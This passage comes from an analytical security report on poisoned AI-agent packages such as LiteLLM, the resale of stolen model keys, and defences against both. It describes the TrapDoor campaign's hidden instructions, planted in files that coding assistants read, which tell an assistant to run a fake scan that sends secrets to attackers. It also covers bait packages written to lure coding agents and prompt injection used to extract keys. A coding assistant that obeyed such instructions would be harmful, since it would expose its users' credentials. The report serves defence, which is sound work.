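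All of these estimates assume that everybody who downloaded the package during the attack received a malicious version, but users who had pinned 1.26.0 did not. The LiteLLM attack shows how much this assumption can inflate an estimate. Okta used LiteLLM's 96 million monthly downloads to estimate that people had downloaded the malware hundreds of thousands of times. Over the two and a half hours before the quarantine, that rate would give about 340,000 downloads, nearly three times the 119,000 that PyPI counted. If a third to a half of Agent Framework's downloads were unpinned, as the estimates for LiteLLM suggest, the figure of 160 would fall to between 55 and 80.

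The number could also be higher because the attack took place on a Tuesday during US working hours, when downloads may have been above the weekly average. As with LiteLLM, though, mirrors and researchers probably account for some of the downloads. The true number of installs was probably between a few dozen and a few hundred.

According to Read, the attacker's inbox captured no more than 50 requests and was on webhook.site's free tier, which accepts at most 100 requests and expires after seven days. This is the best available evidence of how much data the attacker received, but it may be an early count, because Read published the analysis at 22:03 UTC on the day of the attack and machines that had already installed the malware could have kept sending data.

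JFrog later found that the inbox was returning rate-limit errors, according to KBY Technologies. Webhook.site can return such an error when a free inbox is full, so more submissions may have arrived after Wiz's count. The errors could also have had another cause, such as a burst of requests from researchers. If the inbox filled up, the attacker lost any later data, because the malware did not retry and had no second address.

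The install and submission counts would differ even if both were exact. The malware ran each time Python started, so a build job that started Python ten times could send ten submissions after a single install. A container image built during the attack could later start on many machines, and each would send its own submission. Other installs would have produced no submission, such as when a firewall blocked webhook.site or nobody started Python again. Some submissions may have come from security companies that ran the package on isolated test machines.

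Neither count directly measures the number of victims, meaning organisations whose secrets the attacker obtained. Fifty submissions could come from five build jobs at one company. Some could also come from test machines with no real credentials, or from a contractor's laptop with working keys for several clients.

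## What the stolen credentials are worth

A stolen credential earns a thief nothing until somebody uses it. The secrets that malicious packages collect have five main uses, and each requires further work after the theft:

| Use | What the thief must still do | What ends its value |
|---|---|---|
| Reselling access to AI models | Check that the key works and connect it to a resale service | The owner revokes the key, or the account reaches its spending cap |
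| Reading data held with a model provider | Find a login or key that opens past conversations or files | The login expires or the owner revokes it, but the thief keeps any copies |
| Entering a cloud account | Find out what the credential permits, and often gain more permissions | The owner revokes it and removes any accounts the thief has created |
| Acting in business software | Identify the service and what the token permits there | The owner revokes the token, though nobody can recall an email already sent |
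| Publishing malicious packages | Prepare a malicious release and upload it | The owner or the registry revokes the token |

Reselling model access is the newest of the five, and investigators have published the most about what it costs.

### How a stolen key becomes a discount subscription

Model providers charge by the token, a small piece of text that a program sends or a model returns. Token jacking, also called LLMjacking, is the use or resale of model access through stolen credentials. Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the resale services "transfer stations". Many of them advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. Their customers include developers who want cheap access and people in regions where a provider restricts its service.

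Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) also examines this trade. Together, the Unit 42 and Google findings describe the following process:

1. A thief obtains a key and tests it. One group sent requests too small to set off the victims' alerts.
2. A reseller adds the key to a pool on a proxy server, which customers use in place of the provider's own address.
3. Customers buy credit from the reseller, and the proxy forwards their requests with one of the stolen keys.
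4. The provider answers each request and bills the key's owner.
5. When a key stops working, the proxy switches to another.

The thief and the reseller are often different people. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), Google found one group breaking into companies and another selling the access. One of the resellers, Jet Night, has told its customers about several outages, which probably happened because victims had revoked the keys.

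Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. Google's researchers believe it can profit at that price only by using stolen keys, and Google also observed somebody supplying it with them. The price alone would be weak evidence, because a flat-rate service can also profit from customers who use very little.

Other discounts are harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports prices that the security company Bitsight found on criminal forums. A reseller called CloseRouter offered GLM, a Chinese model, at $0.053 per million input tokens, about 5% of the official price of $1.12. But anyone can download GLM's weights and run the model on rented machines, so CloseRouter may not have needed a stolen key.

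Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that advertised cheap access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model. The group also used its software to steal the customers' Anthropic logins, which it sold to other resellers.

Thieves can also use a key themselves. Bitsight found a seller marketing MONST3R-AI, an automated hacking tool into which the buyer pastes stolen model keys. The keys' owners then pay for attacks on other people's systems. Anthropic points out that this also helps hide the attacker, because the activity appears under the owner's name in the provider's records.

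### Sysdig's warning and Microsoft's lawsuit

Token jacking began before the 2026 attacks on agent frameworks. Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024 after investigating an intrusion through a vulnerable version of Laravel, a web application framework. Wiz's *LLMjacking via Laravel exploitation* appears to describe the same incident, in which the intruder stole cloud credentials and tried to use them with Claude 2 and 3. Sysdig estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day if an attacker used the account's full quota.

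In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a US federal court in Virginia. It accused them of stealing API keys from customers of its Azure OpenAI service and selling access to it, along with software for getting round its limits on harmful images. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam who it said had developed the tools.

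The lawsuit disrupted one group, but others continued the trade. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions against decoy AI servers. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* (2026) describes the marketplace behind many of these attacks, silver.inc, which sold access to more than 30 model providers for 40–60% less than the normal price. The attackers looked for servers left open to the internet, so they often didn't need a stolen key.

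### What investigators reported in 2026

Unit 42 says it has responded to "a growing number" of token jacking cases but doesn't say how many. In some of them, attackers found accidentally exposed credentials and connected them to a transfer station within minutes. The charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped the misuse. Business Standard (2026) puts the charges at "millions of dollars", which Unit 42's report doesn't support.

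Unit 42 has fairly good evidence of resale, because it traced many malicious requests to domains running proxy software used by transfer stations. But its report gives no count of cases, so it doesn't show how common such losses are. Palo Alto Networks sells tools for controlling model keys and recommends them in the report, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise its worst cases.

Google reports charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. These figures come from several incidents that Google's Mandiant business investigated in 2026. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* instead gives six-figure costs "in six minutes", a much faster rate.

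Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* (2026) lists three losses: nearly $1 million at one organisation, $600,000 in credits at an AI testing organisation, and a $25,000 bill for a software architect. Unit 42, Google and Okta don't name the victims, so their largest cases may overlap.

These sums are the victim's loss, and the reseller earns far less. In Google's most expensive example, somebody supplying Jet Night used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night would need to sell over 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million.

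### The largest bill a key can produce

The direct loss from a stolen model key can't exceed the smaller of two amounts:

- the unspent part of the account's spending cap
- tokens per minute × price per token × minutes until revocation

The first amount applies only if the provider stops serving requests at the cap. With some caps, the provider only sends a warning, and Unit 42 notes that many providers don't limit an account's use by default.

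GLM's official price is $1.12 per million input tokens. Rate limits differ between providers and accounts, but if this account can send two million input tokens a minute, a thief could spend $2.24 a minute, plus a separate charge for the model's replies. The table compares the $2.24 rate with those from Google's cases, assuming that each continued without a cap.

| Rate of spending | Cost per minute | Revoked after one hour | Revoked after three days |
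|---|---|---|---|
| GLM at two million input tokens a minute | $2.24 | $134 | $9,677 |
| $100,000 a day | $69 | $4,167 | $300,000 |
| $1 million in eight hours | $2,083 | $125,000 | $9 million |

None of the investigators reported a loss near $9 million. At that rate, a quota or the owner would probably stop the spending long before the third day.

An enforced spending cap with $5,000 left would not reduce the one-hour loss in the GLM example, but it would nearly halve the three-day loss. At the Jet Night rate, the thief would reach the cap in less than two and a half minutes, so revoking the key after an hour would save nothing.

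The number of requests is a poor guide to the cost, because a request can contain a few words or an entire codebase. Jagran's *अब डेटा नहीं, AI की चाबी चुरा रहे साइबर अपराधी* (2026) relays a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which attackers sent about 200,000 requests in the first two minutes, almost 100 times the average rate in the Jet Night case. The article does not give their cost. The Jet Night calls cost a little under $2 each, which suggests long texts or expensive models.

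The calculation holds only if the thief can't change the account's limits. According to Unit 42, an attacker with a privileged developer account can create new keys, remove the billing limit and turn off the alerts. TechRadar describes an attacker who got around rate limits by repeatedly creating and deleting service accounts. In such cases, the calculation must include everything the attacker can create as well as the stolen key.

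The owner's financial loss also depends on how the account is billed. 一色 (2026) worries in *AIコーディングのAPIキーが狙われている* that prepaid accounts with automatic top-ups could buy credit repeatedly before the owner notices. ID.nl's *AI-account gehackt via sessietokens* (2026) explains that a thief can use up the allowance on a fixed monthly subscription without increasing the bill.

Unit 42 says victims have very few ways to recover the charges. Okta reports that some providers detect the abuse, log the affected user out and remove the payment card from the account.

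### Conversations, cloud accounts and business data

A thief who wants to read conversations at a model provider usually needs a login session. ID.nl writes that a valid session token gives access to the account's chat history and uploaded files. The token shows that the user has already logged in, so the thief doesn't need a password or a second verification code.

Okta searched data stolen from 5,871 computers and found 561 session tokens for Anthropic, of which 164 had not expired. It found only 24 working API keys, for four AI services. Okta says most of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens, but this depends on counting Google logins, which also cover email and other services. Anthropic tokens came from 404 machines, about 7%.

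That data came from general-purpose malware, which one victim had caught from a tampered game. Malicious agent packages reach fewer people, but those people are more likely to have model keys. The published analyses of the LiteLLM and Microsoft malware list environment variables and credential files as targets, but not browser sessions. An attacker who wanted conversations would therefore need either a key that can retrieve them or access to the requests logged in a gateway's database.

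Cloud credentials can be worth more than model keys because they can also provide access to models. Help Net Security reports that in several of Mandiant's cases, the victim's AI services were off until the attackers turned them on. A company can therefore be billed for AI services it has never used. TechRadar reports that a group Google calls UNC6993 tried to create more keys and enable more services in victims' accounts, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges.

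The thief must first find out what the stolen credential permits, which can be quick. In one intrusion described by Anthropic, attackers went from a single developer token to full administrative control of a cloud environment in about three hours. Other attackers created extra accounts to keep their access, including one disguised as an internal billing tool. Revoking the original credential would not have closed these accounts.

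Tokens for business software are most useful to a thief when they give access to many customers' data at once. Anthropic attributes a series of intrusions to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, using AI agents for nearly all the work.

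An agent's token usually gives access to only one company's systems, so the thief's gain depends on the data and actions available there. The thief could demand payment for a copied support mailbox or use it to send convincing messages to customers. Either takes more work than reselling a model key, but a spending cap doesn't limit the damage.

Attackers use a publishing token to reach new victims rather than to make money immediately. The token may work for only a few hours after they use it, because a malicious release attracts attention, but in that time they can steal thousands of new secrets from other people's machines. If the attackers got LiteLLM's token through the Trivy compromise, they used it in a new attack within five days.

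### How long a stolen key keeps working

PyPI can remove a malicious release, but the model API keys the release copied keep working until their owners revoke them. These keys are bearer tokens, so anyone who has a copy can use them. CloudSEK warns, according to Business Standard, that stolen credentials can remain usable for weeks or months after a package is removed.

The owner may not notice the theft because the key still works for them. If the provider bills monthly, the first sign may be an unexpectedly large invoice. Owners are often slow to revoke even keys that anyone can find. In February 2025 Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding secrets, reported about 12,000 working keys and passwords in a public collection of web pages, according to SC Media's *12K hardcoded API keys and passwords found in public LLM training data*.

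Measured times from theft to first misuse vary widely. In Unit 42's cases, misuse began within minutes. Pillar Security saw attacks on exposed servers begin within hours of the servers appearing in internet scans. The master key to LiteLLM's agent platform was used in October, 136 days after it leaked. None of these cases began with a key stolen by a malicious agent package.

Misuse can also last from hours to weeks. The Jet Night supplier ran up the bill in under eight hours. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen AI key for about three weeks. A politically motivated attacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

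A thief who uses a stolen key heavily gets more from it each hour but is more likely to alert the owner. Light use can therefore be worth more over time, especially if the thief wants computing power for attacks rather than access to sell to many customers.

Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes such an operation, which Amazon observed from 3 October to 5 November 2026. AI agents searched for exposed AI applications, tested the keys they found and added the working ones to a shared pool. The agents charged the model requests they used to find more keys to this pool, so the campaign could continue for a month even if each key lasted only a few days.

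These are individual cases chosen because they were unusual or expensive, so they don't show how quickly keys stolen through packages are typically misused or revoked.

### Whether model keys are the main prize

Anthropic writes that access to AI has become the "sole objective" of multiple criminal groups. That description fits the resellers and the agents Amazon observed, but the malware in agent packages served much broader aims.

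The LiteLLM malware also searched for cryptocurrency wallets. A thief who obtains a wallet's private key can transfer the money at once, and no provider can cancel the key. The owner's only defence is to move the money first. A wallet with a large balance would be worth more to the thief than a model key with a low spending cap.

IT-Administrator's list of the November malware's targets contains no wallets, but an attacker who wanted only model access would not have needed most of the passwords, logins and Azure tokens on it.

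The best evidence also suggests that the LiteLLM attackers, TeamPCP, made money from general credentials. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that during its wider campaign, TeamPCP took cloud secrets such as AWS keys and GitHub tokens from build systems, then profited from them through partnerships with ransomware and extortion groups. Google describes the exposure of model keys through LiteLLM only as a possible consequence.

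Identity compromise was behind 83% of the intrusions in Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), so criminals already made heavy use of such credentials. Malware authors also seem to have added model keys to an existing list of targets. 一色 describes a program called Aoki, whose early versions stole browser cookies, wallets and password-manager data, and whose later versions could also steal logins for AI coding tools.

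To an attacker who poisons packages, cloud credentials with broad permissions are probably the most valuable secrets, since they can lead to company data, more secrets and model access. Code-hosting and publishing tokens come next because they allow further attacks. Model keys rank lower, though they are easy to sell and the attacker needs to know little about the victim. Tokens for business software and access to stored conversations are worth less on average, but the order could reverse for a particular victim. A token for a hospital's patient records could be worth far more than a cloud login with no useful roles.

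No public investigation appears to have traced the misuse of a model key to a poisoned agent framework. Several reports of stolen keys mention LiteLLM, but the thefts happened in other ways. Anthropic reports that attackers used prompt injection to extract keys from services built on LiteLLM, and the agents in Amazon's report looked for gateways exposed to the internet. In one of Google's cases, the attacker exploited a flaw in a LiteLLM gateway to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials.

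Unit 42 comes closest to making the connection. It says attackers have stolen model keys through poisoned npm packages and warns that the credentials taken in the Shai-Hulud and Miasma attacks could supply transfer stations for years. But it doesn't describe tracing a key from an infected package to a fraudulent bill.

A link between a resold key and a particular malicious release would be hard to establish even if it existed. A key contains no record of where someone copied it, and resellers mix keys from many thefts. The owner may also have exposed the same key elsewhere, such as in a public repository. The clearest evidence would be a key that existed only on a machine that ran the malicious release and that strangers began using afterwards.

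## How the threat differs from an ordinary package compromise

Attackers stole credentials through hijacked packages long before anyone built agent frameworks. The case for treating poisoned AI packages as a separate threat rests on five claims:

- The machines that install AI packages hold more secrets.
- Those secrets let a thief act in other services as well as read data.
- Some of the keys cost their owner money as soon as a thief uses them.
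- Projects accept new versions of AI packages more readily.
- AI coding agents choose and install packages that a person might have rejected.

The compromise of Axios on 31 March 2026, one week after the attack on LiteLLM, provides an ordinary case to test them against.

### The Axios compromise

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending requests to web servers. Wiz's *Axios NPM Distribution Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* reports that it is present in about 80% of cloud and code environments and is downloaded about 100 million times a week.

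The attackers spent about two weeks deceiving Axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack [v1.14.1] [0.30.4]*, relays his account. They posed as the founder of a real company and invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding and what he presumes were fake staff profiles. They then arranged a video meeting, where he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. The supposed update he installed was a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control a computer. The attackers used it to get the login for his npm account.

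The attackers published Axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC and 0.30.4 about 40 minutes later. Both versions left the library's own code unchanged but added a dependency on a malicious package that ran during installation. As with LiteLLM in March, the releases bypassed the project's build pipeline, according to SafeDep's *axios Compromised*. The attackers also used the maintainer's account to suppress warnings from users. npm removed both versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first upload.

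The installed malware was another remote access trojan. According to Wiz, it contacted the attackers every 60 seconds and waited for commands, so they could browse each machine and decide what to take. The LiteLLM malware searched for a fixed list of secrets, but an attacker with remote control of a machine could have found the same ones. Some of the machines may well have run agents. Wiz's list of indicators for the attack includes two packages named after OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, though Wiz doesn't explain what role they played.

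Wiz saw the malicious code run in 3% of "affected environments". *North Korean hackers implicated in major supply chain attack* (2026), by the news site Axios (unrelated to the library of the same name), gives the figure as 3% of all the environments Wiz scanned. If "affected" means environments that contain the library, Wiz's wording implies about 2.4% of the total, so the difference is small. But an environment can contain thousands of machines, and neither source gives the number of infected machines.

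Google attributes the attack to UNC1069, which it describes as a financially motivated group linked to North Korea (Security Affairs, *Google links Axios npm supply chain attack to North Korea-linked APT UNC1069*).

### Every package in a process has the same access

Most of the five claims face the same objection. Packages in the same process share its permissions, so a hijacked date-formatting library inside the shop's customer-support agent could copy the same mailbox token and model keys as a hijacked agent framework. By this objection, an agent framework is special only because its presence is a sign that a machine is likely to hold such secrets.

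The objection is right about access, but machines with agent frameworks probably still hold more secrets on average, since many machines that install Axios have no model key or mailbox token. There is little data to test this. GitGuardian's figures for Shai-Hulud 2, which spread through ordinary npm packages, imply an average of 4.8 different secrets per machine and about one working secret for every two machines. No one has published a comparable average for LiteLLM or Microsoft Agent Framework. Someone could calculate one for LiteLLM by counting the machines in the archive of stolen data.

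The objection applies even to model gateways, because they also import other people's packages, and malicious code in any of those packages could read every provider key that the gateway can.

The ability to act in other services also differs only in degree between agents and ordinary programs. An agent that answers emails needs permission to send them, and one with ten tools may need ten tokens, but an ordinary program that sends invoices needs similar permission. The new cloud tokens that the November malware requested depended on managed identities and build permissions, which companies also give to software unrelated to AI.

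Trend Micro says stolen model keys could also let an attacker inject responses into a company's AI products. A key alone would not normally be enough, because the provider sends each reply to whoever made the request. But malicious code inside a gateway could change the model's replies before they reach an agent, which might then run whatever tool the altered reply named. This is closer to a distinct threat, because the attacker could direct a program's actions without holding its tool tokens. The published analyses of the LiteLLM malware describe stolen credentials and a backdoor, but no altered replies.

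Stolen model keys let a thief spend the owner's money immediately, as do cloud credentials, and a cryptocurrency wallet can be worth more than either. In September 2025, an attacker hijacked the npm account of the developer "qix" and added cryptocurrency-stealing code to popular packages. Wiz estimated that the code reached 10% of cloud environments within two hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Code Reached 10% of Cloud Environments*. If a company included the code in its website, it could run in visitors' browsers and steal cryptocurrency without finding a stored key.

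Tenable's *Supply chain attack on Axios npm package* says that in recent supply-chain attacks, attackers usually abused exposed secrets of any kind, not only model keys, within a couple of hours.

### Version ranges are loose outside AI too

The evidence for looser version ranges in AI projects comes mainly from LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* classifies 1,671 of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM as unpinned and only 283 as protected. The 88% figure is the share not classified as protected. The count covers only direct dependents, so it omits packages that would have received LiteLLM through another framework. FutureSearch also did not compare LiteLLM with an ordinary package.

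Axios users also had loose version ranges. SafeDep lists projects that required "^1.14.0" among those exposed. The caret lets npm install any later version below 2.0.0, and npm writes such a range by default when a developer adds a package. Meenakshi S L and Raj (2026), of Endor Labs, point out that the attackers released malicious versions for both the current and older series of Axios to reach as many projects as possible. The attackers evidently expected ordinary projects to accept new releases automatically.

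A project's programming language may matter more than whether it involves AI. By default, npm records the exact versions of installed packages in a lock file, but pip doesn't. Many agent frameworks are Python packages, so they could appear unusually exposed for a reason that affects every Python project.

PyPI (2026) estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned. Someone could repeat the estimate for telnyx, the communications package that the same attackers poisoned three days later. If the share were also 40–50%, the claim about AI packages would lose most of its support.

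Trend Micro also says AI projects have exceptionally deep dependency trees, and names DSPy, MLflow, CrewAI and OpenHands among the projects that depend on LiteLLM. All four proposed changes on the day of the attack to keep the malicious versions out. LiteLLM can therefore reach people who never chose it, but Trend Micro gives no measurements for other software, and JavaScript projects also often have hundreds of indirect dependencies.

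### When a coding agent picks the package

Coding agents can add packages to a project as they write code. An attacker trying to get a malicious package installed can therefore target the agent as well as the developer, and two campaigns in 2026 appear to have done so.

In the first campaign, which the security company ReversingLabs calls PromptMink, attackers published npm packages with useful functions for cryptocurrency programs. These bait packages contained no malicious code but depended on other packages that did. When npm removed a malicious package, the attackers replaced it and kept the bait, along with any reputation it had gained. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, counts 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months and attributes them to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea.

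On 28 February, a commit that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus model as a co-author added the malicious dependency to an automated trading agent project. Pezo also found a bot on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that had used one of the bait packages for a function it needed. He believes the attackers wrote their documentation to appeal to coding agents, and that the packages deceived agents more successfully than people. Two cases are too few to support that comparison, especially without a count of the people who installed the same packages.

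The co-author line also doesn't show whether the model found the package or the developer asked for it by name. Such lines are easy to forge, too, because they are only text in a commit. Panther, which makes security-monitoring software, describes a related campaign that falsified commit authorship to make malicious repositories look trustworthy. Nothing suggests that anyone forged the line here.

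Pezo considers tricking a coding agent "not much different" in principle from tricking a developer. The practical difference, he says, is that attackers can test the lure beforehand. They can show the same model many versions of a package description and publish the one it selects most often. The Axios attackers could not run such tests on the maintainer they targeted.

The second campaign, TrapDoor, began on 22 May. The Hacker News (2026), citing research by the security company Socket, reports more than 34 malicious packages on npm, PyPI and the Rust registry. Their names suggested tools for cryptocurrency, AI development or security checks. The packages could steal credentials without involving a model, but the campaign also planted hidden instructions in files that coding assistants read. The instructions told the assistant to run a supposed security scan that would find secrets and send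 them to the attackers.

The attackers also opened pull requests to add such files to established AI projects, including LangChain and Langflow. According to The Hacker News, Socket thinks they were testing whether the files could get in through normal contributions. The article doesn't report that any project accepted the files.

Coding agents may well increase the number of malicious installations, but they can do this with any package. A coding agent that adds Axios to a website creates the same opportunity for attackers as one that adds an agent framework. The malicious commit to Azure/durabletask in June also targeted users of coding tools, though durabletask is not an agent framework. This risk comes from a change in how people write software and is mostly not specific to AI packages.

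### Comparing the expected yield

The remaining argument for a difference is that agent packages lead attackers to better machines. A simple formula shows how much better those machines would have to be:

**Expected yield = N × r × Σ(p × q × v)**

- N is the number of installs of the malicious release.
- r is the share of installs on which the code runs and reports back.
- p is the chance that a machine holds a particular kind of secret.
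- q is the chance that the secret still works when the thief tries it.
- v is what a working secret of that kind is worth to the thief.

The sum (Σ) of p × q × v over every kind of secret is the expected value of one machine that reports back. More secrets per machine would raise p, while authority to act and keys that can be used to spend money would raise v. Loose version ranges and careless coding agents would raise N.

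Wiz's figure for Axios works out to about 9,900 downloads a minute, roughly six times LiteLLM's normal rate and more than 2,000 times Microsoft Agent Framework's. If the same share of downloads led to theft, the average Agent Framework machine would have to be worth more than 2,000 times as much to an attacker as the average Axios machine for the attacker to gain as much in the same time.

Suppose that an attacker could poison either a widely used general package, with 100,000 malicious installs, or an agent framework with 5,000. In both cases the code reports back from 30% of installs, and half of the stolen secrets still work. **All the numbers in this example are illustrative**, including those in the tables:

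| Secret | Value if it works (v) | Chance present, general package (p) | Chance present, agent framework (p) | Expected value per reporting machine, general package | Expected value per reporting machine, agent framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model key | $100 | 5% | 80% | $2.50 | $40 |
| Cloud credential | $1,000 | 10% | 30% | $50 | $150 |
| Business-software token | $200 | 5% | 40% | $5 | $40 |
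| Publishing token | $500 | 5% | 10% | $12.50 | $25 |
| **Total** | | | | **$70** | **$255** |

Each agent framework machine is worth over three and a half times as much to the thief. But the general package reports from 30,000 machines and the framework from only 1,500, so the general package yields $2.1 million and the framework $382,500. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed (illustrative) | General package | Agent framework | Larger yield |
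|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,100,000 | $382,500 | General package |
| Every framework machine holds all four secrets | $2,100,000 | $1,350,000 | General package |
| A model key is worth $10,000 | $9,525,000 | $6,322,500 | General package |
| The framework has 30,000 malicious installs | $2,100,000 | $2,295,000 | Agent framework |
| The general package's code reports from 5% of installs | $350,000 | $382,500 | Agent framework |

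Only a change in the number of reporting machines, through N or r, could reverse the result. No price for model keys would reverse it, because the framework's machines are only 16 times as likely to hold one, while the general package has 20 times as many installs. With the other numbers unchanged, the framework would overtake the general package if it had about 27,500 installs.

That makes popularity the crucial assumption, and AI packages vary widely in popularity. Trend Micro cites a Wiz finding that LiteLLM was present in 36% of the cloud environments Wiz analysed, a little under half the share for Axios. An attacker could reasonably prefer LiteLLM to most general packages. Targeting Microsoft Agent Framework, which has a smaller audience, would be hard to justify by expected yield alone.

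The formula also assumes that the thief can use everything they steal. In this example, a thief with time to examine only 1,500 machines would get $105,000 from the general package and $382,500 from the framework, because machines with the framework installed are more promising targets. But software can do much of the sorting. According to The Hacker News, some of the TrapDoor packages automatically tested stolen AWS and GitHub tokens. As such checks become easier to run, an attacker gains less from starting with more promising machines.

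The formula also omits the effort needed to gain publishing rights. The Axios attackers prepared a deception aimed at one person. If the LiteLLM token came from the Trivy compromise, LiteLLM's attackers got it in a theft that affected many projects at once. An attacker may choose a smaller package because its credential is already available.

An average value is also misleading for publishing tokens. Most would give access to packages that few people use, but a token for Axios or LiteLLM would let the thief start another large attack. The value of such a token is roughly the expected yield of that attack.

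### What the LiteLLM attackers were after

If model keys add so little to what attackers can steal, the attackers may have had other reasons to choose LiteLLM. Trend Micro says the campaign "did not specifically target AI infrastructure" and that LiteLLM was caught up in it. The Cloud Security Alliance, a security industry body, says it did.

The group's choice of other victims supports Trend Micro's view. Between the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM, the group compromised KICS and spread a worm through npm. The worm used whatever access it found, looking up every package that a stolen token could publish and poisoning them automatically. It infected 28 packages from one publisher in under a minute.

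The malware's targets were similarly broad. It searched for more than 50 categories of sensitive data and focused particularly on machines that help run the Solana cryptocurrency network. It also copied every environment variable, whether or not they included model keys.

Trend Micro also points to the victims the group advertised, including job platforms, payment companies and online shops, and calls the choice "opportunistic, not strategic". However, Trend Micro is contrasting criminals with state intelligence services, and a criminal who takes any available victim could still have a special interest in model keys.

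The best evidence for the Cloud Security Alliance's view is that the attackers put the code in the proxy server file of LiteLLM 1.82.7. It ran when a program loaded the proxy server, so it reached the installations most likely to hold keys for several providers. According to Trend Micro, Endor Labs found three successive versions of the code in that file, which suggests the attackers worked on it with some care. Thirteen minutes after that release, though, they added the startup hook, apparently to reach as many machines as possible.

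The attackers also prepared a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own, so they had planned for this package. They had used a similar address in the Trivy attack, one that misspelled Aqua Security's name, so the LiteLLM address is more a sign of disguise than of an interest in AI.

The attackers probably chose LiteLLM because it is popular and its users have many kinds of valuable credentials, which is consistent with Trend Micro's view of the whole campaign. There is weaker evidence that the campaign targeted AI systems in particular.

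A complete list of the publishing tokens the group held on 24 March would be the best evidence for settling the dispute. If the attackers had tokens for equally popular packages unrelated to AI and left them unused, they probably preferred an AI target. If they used every valuable token they had, LiteLLM was one opportunity among several. Private messages from before the attack, or records of which stolen credentials the group tested first, could also explain the choice.

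Trend Micro's breakdown of the malware describes no step that opens the gateway's database and decrypts the provider keys stored there. An attacker who mainly wanted model keys would have had good reason to include one, so its presence would have been strong evidence of that aim.

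## Which defences would have limited the damage

To profit from a poisoned package, an attacker has to publish it, get it onto other people's machines, reach secrets there and use those secrets before their owners revoke them. A project's maintainers can block the first step. If they fail, the companies that install the package can still block the later ones.

### Making releases harder to hijack

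Trusted publishing would have removed the stored token that the LiteLLM attackers probably used in March. PyPI recommends trusted publishing wherever the build service supports it, and reports that LiteLLM and telnyx have since adopted it. Setup normally takes a few lines of configuration, but PyPI's list of supported services in April did not include CircleCI, where LiteLLM built its releases. Dholakia and Jaff therefore planned the change around GitHub Actions.

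A project also has to delete its old tokens, because PyPI will still accept them. npm no longer leaves this entirely to maintainers. In December 2025 it revoked its older "classic" tokens, which had no expiry date, and limited new publishing tokens to 90 days.

Trusted publishing might not have ended the March attack, because the attackers also had a token for Dholakia's GitHub account and could have tried to start an official release with it. To guard against this, a project on GitHub can make the publishing job wait until a particular person approves it, as PyPI recommends.

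Requiring approval slows releases, which is why LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule in October. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* quotes the company as saying it did so "to accommodate the temporary push for more frequent releases". After that, two stolen tokens were enough to start and approve the malicious release. Approval is safer if it requires something a thief can't copy, such as a hardware security key. Even LiteLLM's original rule, which tied approval to one office laptop, might not have stopped the attacker, who had an organisation owner's rights. IT-Administrator reports that the attacker used them to turn off branch protection and install an altered release workflow.

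Provenance records help users notice a release that did not come through the usual workflow. PyPI offers them through trusted publishing. LiteLLM published with a stored token before March, so those releases would not have had any. The main weakness of provenance records is that a hijacked workflow produces genuine ones, as TanStack's did.

In the October attack, the build record for LiteLLM's container image named its source as Berri-AI/litellm, according to Help Net Security, while the real repository is BerriAI/litellm. Verifying only the signature would not have caught the mismatch, but automatically comparing the source with the expected repository name would have. A person could easily have missed the extra hyphen. The same comparison would not have caught the TanStack attack, because the repository, workflow and branch were all correct.

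In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, in which the build job proves its identity each time it signs, so there is no longer a stored key to steal. But this would not have prevented the October release, because the official pipeline signed it.

Comparing a package with its public source code would have exposed more of these attacks. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), from Mozilla.ai, warns that the risk rises when the two don't match. In both LiteLLM attacks and the Microsoft attack, the public source was clean. Okta suggests tools that build packages directly from source repositories. A company that built LiteLLM from its official tag in October would have avoided the malware. But building every package from source takes time and extra tools, and it would not help against a malicious commit such as the one in Azure/durabletask in June.

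### Controlling what gets installed

Pinning with hashes makes an installer accept only files that someone has already chosen. According to PyPI, the common command "pip freeze" records version numbers without hashes, so it does not provide this protection. Someone also has to update the pinned versions, including when a dependency needs a security fix.

The best evidence that pinning works comes from March. PyPI's estimate of unpinned installations implies that at least half of LiteLLM's installations did not fetch the malicious releases. Comet, which makes tools for testing AI applications, audited a limited set of projects and found that lock files had completely protected the repositories that used them, as one would expect from how lock files work.

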